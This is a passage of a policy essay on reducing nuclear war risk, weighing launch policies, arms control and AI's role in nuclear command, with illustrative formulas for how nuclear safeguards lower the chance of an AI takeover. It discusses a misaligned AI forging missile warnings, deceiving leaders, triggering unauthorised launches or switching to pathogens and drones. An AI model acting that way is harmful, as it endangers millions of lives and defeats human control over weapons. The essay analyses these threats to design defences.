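| Sole purpose | Nuclear weapons would serve only to deter or answer a nuclear attack | The Biden administration considered this and rejected it in 2022 |
| Shared launch authority | A US president would need someone else's consent, at least to strike first | Members of Congress have introduced bills since 2016, but none has become law |

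Ending the policy of launch under attack would help most against a forged warning, because waiting half an hour would show that the warning was false. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, argued for ending the policy, and Kimball wants nuclear states to move away from prompt retaliation.

The deterrence case against waiting to launch is that an enemy who knew the United States would wait could destroy its 400 land-based missiles in their silos. That would be a serious loss, but it would not disarm the United States. An enemy that aimed two warheads at each silo to be sure would use 800 warheads to destroy about 400, and American submarines at sea would still carry several hundred. Russia has more reason to worry, since it keeps more of its warheads on land and most of its missile submarines are usually in port. China's new silos give it a similar problem, because missiles in known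 places are most useful if they are fired early.

An attack might also kill the leaders before they could respond, so a government that gave up launching on warning would need a trusted successor or officers with authority to retaliate. Without either, it might turn to an automatic system such as Perimeter. It would then be less likely to be deceived into launching, but would take on more risk by delegating launch decisions to the system.

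Lowering alert levels makes weapons physically slower to launch, so a frightened leader can't remove the delay just by changing his mind. Governments have lowered them quickly before. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 older missiles off alert, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet steps about a week later, without negotiating a treaty. But the Cold War was ending, and neither leader expected an attack. The main objection is still that countries would race to make their missiles ready again in a crisis, and the side that finished first could be tempted to strike.

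A promise offers much less protection if it can be reversed in minutes. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's territory, but crews could restore the old targets almost at once, and neither country could check where the other's missiles were aimed. A promise about AI in nuclear command has the same two weaknesses.

No first use is stricter than sole purpose, though the two are often treated as the same policy. A state with a sole-purpose policy might still fire first if it believed a nuclear attack was about to begin, which a no-first-use promise would forbid. Supporters hope either policy would make rivals less afraid of a surprise attack and so less inclined to fire early. In 2024, China proposed a no-first-use treaty among the five main nuclear powers. Kimball supports sole purpose.

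The strongest objection comes from countries that rely on American protection. Japan, South Korea and several NATO members want an enemy to fear that even a conventional invasion could lead to nuclear war. If they lost confidence in that threat, some might build their own nuclear weapons. The Biden administration concluded in 2022 that both policies were unacceptably risky, given the non-nuclear weapons America's rivals were developing.

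Rivals may not believe such promises either. The Soviet Union promised no first use in 1982, but documents found in East Germany after the Cold War showed Warsaw Pact forces practising early nuclear strikes. A promise also wouldn't reduce the number of enemy missiles that could reach a country's silos, so fear of a disarming strike would remain.

Neither policy would do much against deception. A president who believed Russian missiles were on their way would think Russia had used nuclear weapons first, and could retaliate without breaking his promise.

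Proposals to end the president's sole authority have a similar gap. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would require a declaration of war by Congress before a president could order a nuclear first strike. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggested that the defence secretary should confirm that such an order was genuine and the attorney general should confirm that it was legal. Both plans let the president act alone when the country is under nuclear attack, and a convincing false alarm would trigger the same exception. The plans include it because a second official might be dead or unreachable, and an enemy could otherwise prevent retaliation by killing one person.

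A law requiring two officials to agree would add little protection if both had read the same AI-written briefing. It would work better if it also gave them separate advisers and sources.

### After New START

The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026, and no treaty now limits the two largest arsenals. The Trump administration promised a "new era" of arms control with more countries, but Kimball wrote in September that it had not engaged constructively with either Russia or China.

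Without a treaty, the United States and Russia could quickly deploy more weapons, though neither has to build more. The United States has about 1,900 warheads in reserve and could load many of them onto its existing missiles and bombers. The Arms Control Association warns that the American and Russian arsenals could grow for the first time in decades.

China has about 600 warheads, compared with roughly 3,700 in the American stockpile, and the Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. China refuses to join talks on limits while its arsenal is so much smaller. A limit of 1,000 warheads each would let China build about 400 more and require the United States to give up about 2,700. But a new treaty covering only the United States and Russia would cap the American arsenal while China's grew.

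Some American strategists think the United States needs more nuclear weapons because it may have to deter Russia and China at the same time. Vaddi takes the problem seriously but told ChinaTalk that doubling the arsenal would be slow and a poor use of money. The case for more warheads is also weaker if they would sit in silos an enemy can target.

### How much smaller arsenals would help

Moderate cuts to arsenals would reduce the harm in the worst case by less than their size suggests. In the famine modelling by Xia and colleagues, a war with 500 warheads of 100 kilotons used 89 per cent fewer warheads than the largest war, which used 4,400, but left only 53 per cent fewer people without food. The comparison is rough because the wars involved different countries and the amount of soot they would produce is disputed.

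Cuts could still reduce other dangers. Retiring missiles on high alert would limit what an intruder could fire, even if the total stockpile hardly changed. Retiring any missile also leaves fewer crews who could be deceived and less equipment to protect.

Very small arsenals, however, might tempt an enemy to strike first. With a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 hidden launchers, an attacker had about a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. Against only 10 launchers, the chance would be

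0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

Cheating would also matter more if arsenals were smaller. Twenty hidden warheads would add about 1 per cent to an arsenal of 1,550 but double an arsenal of 20. Governments that feared cheating might rush to rebuild their arsenals in a crisis.

This is a strong argument against cutting to a few dozen vulnerable weapons, but a much weaker one against cutting from thousands to several hundred. Its strength also depends on where the weapons are. Britain has fewer warheads than China and no missiles on land, but it keeps a submarine at sea that an attacker would have to find. In 2013 the Obama administration judged that the United States could safely cut its deployed strategic warheads by up to a third below the New START limit, to about 1,000. It hoped to negotiate matching Russian cuts, which never came. If AI made submarines easier to find, the lowest safe number would rise.

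### Moving targets away from cities

War planners could also reduce deaths by choosing different targets. A war against missile silos and remote bases would burn fewer cities and should cool the climate much less. American policy already rejects deliberate attacks on civilians, but many command posts, ports and weapons factories are in or near cities. Planners would have to leave out some of these targets or attack them with conventional weapons. One drawback is that strikes on silos would cause more fallout, because a warhead has to explode close to the ground to destroy a silo.

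The deterrence objection to aiming weapons at an enemy's nuclear forces is that it looks like preparation for a disarming strike, so the enemy might respond by building more missiles or planning to fire them sooner. Destroying hundreds of silos also takes hundreds of warheads, whereas a state with a small arsenal usually deters by threatening cities. Governments may therefore find it hard to keep very small arsenals while choosing targets far from cities.

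Outsiders also cannot check what a missile is aimed at. Aiming missiles away from cities would help against an AI only if the AI had to use existing war plans. An AI that could forge a launch order but not write a new plan would be limited to targets that planners had already approved, while one that could enter its own coordinates could aim at cities again.

### Using AI to reduce nuclear risk

AI could make some of these agreements easier to keep. More than 60 specialists discussed the possibilities at a meeting in February 2026, and the Federation of American Scientists published the results. It recommends starting with tasks in which a failure would do limited harm, such as maintenance, searching for software flaws, sorting satellite images and helping to verify treaties. These options are based on expert opinion and meant for discussion, and the federation reports no trial of AI in verifying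 a nuclear treaty.

Sorting images is probably the most realistic use. Suppose inspectors had a million satellite images to search for undeclared silos, and software wrongly flagged one in 1,000. Analysts would have about 1,000 false leads to check instead of a million images. The software could still miss a well-hidden site, and it couldn't count the warheads inside a missile's nose cone, which inspectors did in person under New START. Each side would also need to trust the software, which would be easier if each ran its own on images that both had.

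The UN General Assembly also called for research into AI that could help verify disarmament, in the same resolution that the nuclear states declined to support.

AI might let a state manage with fewer weapons. Long suggests that if a missile failed at launch, AI could quickly find another to hit the same target. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state has 100 targets and its missiles fail at launch 15 per cent of the time. If planners assign two missiles to each target in advance, they need 200 to hit about 98 targets on average. If software could detect each failure and assign one replacement, about 115 missiles would hit the same number. But Long considers it risky to let an AI redesign an attack in real time, even with a president's permission.

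Vaddi describes another way the United States might need fewer nuclear weapons. It might reserve two or three for a single mobile launcher because it can't be sure where the launcher is. If drones already in the area could find and destroy the launcher with conventional explosives, planners could assign those weapons to other targets or retire them. But Russia and China would see these drones as a threat to their ability to retaliate, and might respond by building more launchers, which could enlarge their arsenals.

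AI may be more clearly useful for keeping leaders in contact. The Federation of American Scientists mentions CATALINK, a proposed hotline between nuclear states that would keep working when ordinary networks failed. Long adds that AI could help reroute messages after an attack had damaged the usual channels. Rerouting could help leaders stop a war as well as fight one, provided the equipment could also verify who was speaking.

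One speaker at the February meeting argued that slow diplomatic exchanges between people can help calm a confrontation. An AI that translated or sorted messages might save useful minutes, but one that drafted instant replies could remove a pause in which someone might have reconsidered a threat.

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Washington could use such a channel to tell Beijing that an AI, not the American government, had caused an attack, but only if Beijing answered. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American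 defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart, who declined to take the call.

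## How far nuclear work lowers the risk from AI

An AI with no way to use nuclear weapons could still turn to pathogens, drones, money or persuasion, which limits how much any nuclear safeguard or treaty can do against a misaligned AI. Such alternatives matter much less in a war between governments, because a government that can't fire its missiles rarely has another way to destroy its enemy.

### Aird's order of priorities

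Michael Aird, writing as MichaelA, is one of the few people who have asked what a nuclear step in an AI takeover would mean for nuclear policy. Much nuclear work tries to make leaders less willing to fire many weapons at cities. Aird thinks this is close to useless against a misaligned AI, which would not need a leader's permission. He thinks it could be more useful to change the size and structure of nuclear forces so that exploding many weapons over cities becomes difficult or impossible.

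Aird then questions whether nuclear policy is the right place to start. Someone worried about an AI takeover might do more good by working on the AI itself, for example by developing technical methods to prevent misalignment, or by guarding against other tools an AI could use, such as biological weapons and hacking. He still sees a plausible case for some nuclear work as one of several layers of defence, at least once funders have enough money and people and have taken the easier opportunities.

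Aird admitted he had "hardly thought about it", and he drafted the post in about three hours. His claim about leaders is right for an unauthorised launch but wrong for deception. An AI that forges a missile warning needs a president who will fire before any warheads land, and an AI that tries to provoke a war needs governments willing to fight one. Leaders who are slow to use nuclear weapons would be a serious obstacle to both plans.

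Funders have since put some money into this layer of defence. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* now gives particular attention to the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Corporation of New York awarded $500,000 to the Arms Control Association, which is working with the European Leadership Network and an AI-risk centre on practical safeguards.

### The case for known weapons first

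The 2022 proposal to cut launch-ready arsenals as protection against AI called the subject under-researched. One reader agreed strongly, arguing that only a handful of weapons threaten catastrophe for 8 billion people and that "we should secure ourselves against the known credible existential threats first", before weapons nobody can yet imagine. Another reader suggested that if developers ever used a friendly AI for one decisive act to make the world safe, that act could include neutralising all nuclear weapons.

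Others want to move attention away from takeover scenarios altogether. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology industry is "too busy dreaming up imaginary doomsday scenarios" to notice a real confrontation between nuclear powers. The AI Frontiers essay on AI and nuclear war similarly criticizes researchers and policymakers who worry about AI launching nuclear weapons. Slovic and Lin argue that existing AI, with no hostile intent, could contribute to a nuclear war by overwhelming leaders with information. These writers think the urgent work is to check intelligence reports and give leaders time to think, whereas the readers of the 2022 proposal were more concerned with the weapons themselves.

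There are two good reasons to secure known weapons first. Engineers can inspect a missile silo for weak points, which they can't do with a weapon that doesn't exist. An AI only slightly more capable than people would also have to rely mostly on weapons people had already built. But pathogens and armed drones exist too, and RAND's team judged pathogens more capable of causing extinction than nuclear weapons, so securing known weapons first doesn't necessarily mean starting with nuclear weapons. In Scientific American, Michael Vermeer recommends cutting the number of warheads, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance together, because all three would help whether the danger came from AI or from people.

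### A formula for the risk removed

A simple formula can show what a nuclear safeguard would achieve against a misaligned AI. Let *T* be the chance that an AI attempts a takeover, *N* the chance that nuclear weapons would be decisive in the attempt, *B* the share of those cases that the safeguard blocks, and *S* the chance that the AI then succeeds by another means. The safeguard reduces the risk of a takeover by

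*T* × *N* × *B* × (1 − *S*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that *T* is 10 per cent, *N* is 5 per cent, *B* is 50 per cent and *S* is 80 per cent. The reduction is

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.0005,

which is 0.05 per cent, or one chance in 2,000. If the AI had no other means, the same safeguard would remove 0.25 per cent, so substitution has cost it four-fifths of its value.

Work on the AI itself has a large advantage because it reduces *T*, the chance of an attempt by any means. Cutting *T* from 10 per cent to 9 per cent would lower the risk from nuclear attempts by 0.05 percentage points, as much as the safeguard does, and would also prevent some attempts that used pathogens or drones. If half of all attempts succeeded, the total reduction would be 0.5 percentage points, ten times the safeguard's. This supports Aird's order of priorities, provided that cutting *T* by a tenth is less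 than ten times as hard as building the safeguard.

Changing one figure at a time shows how much the result depends on each:

| Change to the example | Risk removed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05% |
| The safeguard blocks every nuclear case | 0.10% |
| Nuclear weapons would be decisive in 0.5% of attempts | 0.005% |
| Nuclear weapons would be decisive in 25% of attempts | 0.25% |
| Another means succeeds 99% of the time | 0.0025% |
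| Another means succeeds 10% of the time | 0.225% |

In the original example, *N* reduces the result most, because it excludes 95 per cent of attempts before the safeguard has any effect. The value of *N* is also little more than a guess. Better engineering can at most double the result, because *B* can't rise above 100 per cent. So once a safeguard is reasonably good, whether the AI has an alternative matters more than whether engineers can close the remaining gaps.

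People also disagree about *B*. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that even a superintelligence must obey the limits of physics, information theory and computation, so practical barriers might hold against it. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on their RAND report, replies that people have already defeated several of the barriers it recommends, such as isolated networks. The commentary considers it more promising to make an attacker persuade several people in a row, and it supports letting fewer people near weapons of mass destruction. It also points out that a barrier around a weapon works regardless of who built the AI or whom it serves. This raises *T* in the formula, because the attempts then include those by a dictator or a criminal group using an obedient AI.

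### How many other means there are

The value of *S* depends on how much harm an AI would have to do. The commentary describes an AI that kills 1 per cent of humanity and frightens the rest into submission. The AI might use chemical weapons, poisoned food or water, nuclear power stations or hacked self-driving cars, and the commentary argues that people probably could not guard all of them well enough. If an AI instead had to cripple every major government within a day, most of these alternatives would be too slow or too weak, and keeping it from using nuclear weapons would prevent more takeovers.

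Closing one route is also worth more once people have closed the others. As a made-up example, suppose an AI can try nuclear weapons, a pathogen and drones, each with an independent 60 per cent chance of success. It succeeds with a probability of

1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94.

Removing nuclear weapons lowers this to 84 per cent, a drop of about 10 percentage points. Removing the pathogen as well lowers it to 60 per cent, a drop of 24 points, and removing the drones lowers it to zero, a drop of 60. The total reduction is the same in any order, but closing the first route brings little benefit. This is a better argument for treating nuclear work as one layer of defence than any estimate of what it achieves alone. It also means nuclear safeguards would be a poor investment if nobody intended to work on pathogens.

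### If closing the nuclear route buys time

The formula assumes the AI could switch to a substitute at once. But an AI that had planned to use missiles might need months to have a pathogen made, and would have to order materials and deceive laboratory staff. Suppose this takes eight months and the AI's developers have a 5 per cent chance of discovering the plan each month. The probability that the plan stays secret is 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66, so *S* falls from 80 per cent to about 53 per cent. The safeguard would then remove about 0.12 per cent of the risk, more than twice as much as before.

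Nuclear work lowers the risk most when an AI expects engineers to shut it down within hours, because it would not have time to use a pathogen instead. This case is closer to the last line of the table, where another means succeeds only 10 per cent of the time.

Delay could also help the AI. If it could not use nuclear weapons this year, it might wait until it controlled robot factories and then win more easily. A safeguard could also discourage a clumsy early attempt that might have failed and warned everyone. Or the AI could switch to a deadlier method. A nuclear attack would probably leave survivors, while a combination of engineered pathogens might leave very few. The formula counts only takeovers, so it would not include the additional deaths.

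### What each measure does on each route

The four routes to a launch need different defences, and few measures help on all of them:

| Measure | Unauthorised launch | Deception | Delegation | War between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks, codes and two-person rules | Helps | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Independent warning sensors | No effect | Helps | Helps | Helps a little |
| Fail-safe reviews | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps a little |
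| Destroying missiles after launch | Helps, but could backfire | Helps if officials find the fraud in time | Helps if people keep the codes | Could backfire |
| Storing warheads apart from missiles | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps, but could backfire in a crisis |
| Promises of human control | No effect | No effect | Helps | Little effect |
| Strict limits on AI in command systems | Helps | Helps | Helps | Little effect |
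| Ending launch under attack | No effect | Helps | Could backfire | Helps |
| No first use | No effect | Little effect | No effect | Helps if rivals believe it |
| Crisis hotlines | Helps after the launch | Helps, unless the AI can forge calls | Little effect | Helps |
| Moderate cuts, especially to weapons on alert | Helps | Helps a little | Helps a little | Helps a little |
| Cuts to a few dozen vulnerable weapons | Helps | Could backfire | Could backfire | Could backfire |

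These entries are judgements based on how the measures work, and no government has tested any of them against a capable AI. Storing warheads apart from their delivery systems does well because it adds hours of manual work before a launch, whether the order comes from a hacker, a deceived president or a machine. The promises governments have made most readily are about human control, and they address only the last of these routes.

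Most of the possible backfires come from a government's fear of losing its ability to retaliate, which could lead it to fire on a doubtful warning or automate its response. The exception is destroying missiles after launch, where the dangers are that someone could steal the codes or that a president could fire too readily.

### The benefit against ordinary nuclear war

Someone who thinks an AI takeover is impossible could still support most of these measures. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 forecasters with strong records of accuracy how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert put the chance at 5 per cent and the median forecaster at 1 per cent. They also estimated what two policies would achieve:

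| | Experts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in risk from a secure crisis network between leaders | 25% | 15% |
| Chance that governments set one up | 15% | 10% |
| The same chance after $500 million of funding | 25% | 18% |
| Reduction in risk from fail-safe reviews in every nuclear state | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that governments carry them out | 15% | 7% |
| The same chance after $500 million of funding | 30% | 10% |

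The experts thought these two policies and four others would together halve the risk, and the forecasters expected a 42 per cent reduction.

These answers give a rough value for the money. On the experts' figures, spending $500 million on the crisis network would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by

0.10 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.00125,

or one in 800. Since the catastrophe would kill at least 10 million people, this saves an expected 12,500 lives or more, at $40,000 each or less. The forecasters' figures give 1,200 lives at about $420,000 each. Both costs are far below the roughly $10 million or more that American government agencies typically count as the value of saving one life. Multiplying median answers in this way is crude, and the forecasts are opinions about events that have never happened. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) found extraordinary uncertainty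 in such numbers, which it attributes mainly to deep disagreement about how escalation works.

The benefit against AI is harder to compare. If $500 million raised the chance of adopting the safeguard in the formula by ten percentage points, it would remove 0.005 per cent of the takeover risk. If a quarter of takeovers killed all 8 billion people, this would save an expected 100,000 lives. The crisis network would save 625,000 on the experts' figures if the average catastrophe killed 500 million people instead of the minimum of 10 million. Either benefit could be larger, but the estimate for AI uses invented inputs, and the network looks worthwhile without that estimate.

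A commenter in *Nearterm extinction risk from AI is wildly closer to total AI x-risk*, an online exchange about priorities, similarly guesses that any nuclear project good enough to rank among the best for future generations would look "tremendous" for the lives it saved now, and that those lives should be most of the reason to fund it. The commenter had favoured keeping spending on easy nuclear projects and research below 1 per cent of any additional money for AI, because the near-term risks from AI seemed larger, more likely and more neglected.

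That ranking could change if arsenals grew. Carl Shulman, whom Aird quotes in the *Appendix* to his nuclear research ideas, agrees that today's weapons are very unlikely to cause extinction directly. But he calculates that the United States and China could build millions of warheads in about a decade if they spent as large a share of their economies on defence as the United States did in the 1950s, and half of that on nuclear weapons. Economic growth driven by AI could multiply that number. Two million warheads of 100 kilotons each could severely damage 68 million square kilometres, or 46 per cent of the world's land, if the damaged areas did not overlap. RAND's reassuring conclusion about nuclear weapons would no longer hold, so a treaty that prevented such a build-up might lower the risk from AI more than cutting existing arsenals would.

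### When the two aims conflict

Preventing ordinary nuclear war and keeping nuclear weapons away from an AI usually call for the same measures, but not always. Giving more officers the authority to retaliate discourages an enemy from trying to win by killing the president, but it also gives an AI more people to deceive. Extra launch channels and automatic backups involve the same trade-off, so a government would want more of them if it mainly feared a surprise attack and fewer if it mainly feared an intruder.

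Using AI in nuclear forces creates a similar conflict. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, expects AI to help with tasks such as predicting equipment maintenance, but warns of significant risks, some inherent in machine learning. Better analysis of sensor data might prevent a repeat of the 1980 false alarm. But if the software came from a misaligned AI, it would already be inside the system the locks protect.

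Some people might also want to keep nuclear weapons as a last resort against AI, for high-altitude explosions like those Vermeer studied. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so complete disarmament would remove a possible threat against a reckless project. Neither argument is a strong objection to moderate cuts. Even with only 1,000 deployed warheads, the United States would have far more than it needed for Vermeer's largest estimate of about 150 explosions. Retaliation by other nuclear states would be a problem whatever the size of the arsenal.

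Slowing the race to build advanced AI would serve both aims. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race increases the chance that people lose control of AI, as well as the danger of war. They think China doesn't yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and they want the United States to improve AI safety, alone and with others, without provoking a race. *Against racing to AGI* adds that a race leaves governments less time to calm crises and negotiate agreements. In the formula, a slower race would reduce *T* if developers used the time to make their systems safer, because the AI would then have less chance to turn to another weapon. But if one nuclear power tried to impose a slowdown on another by bombing its data centres, nuclear war would become more likely, so a slowdown serves both aims only if both countries accept it.
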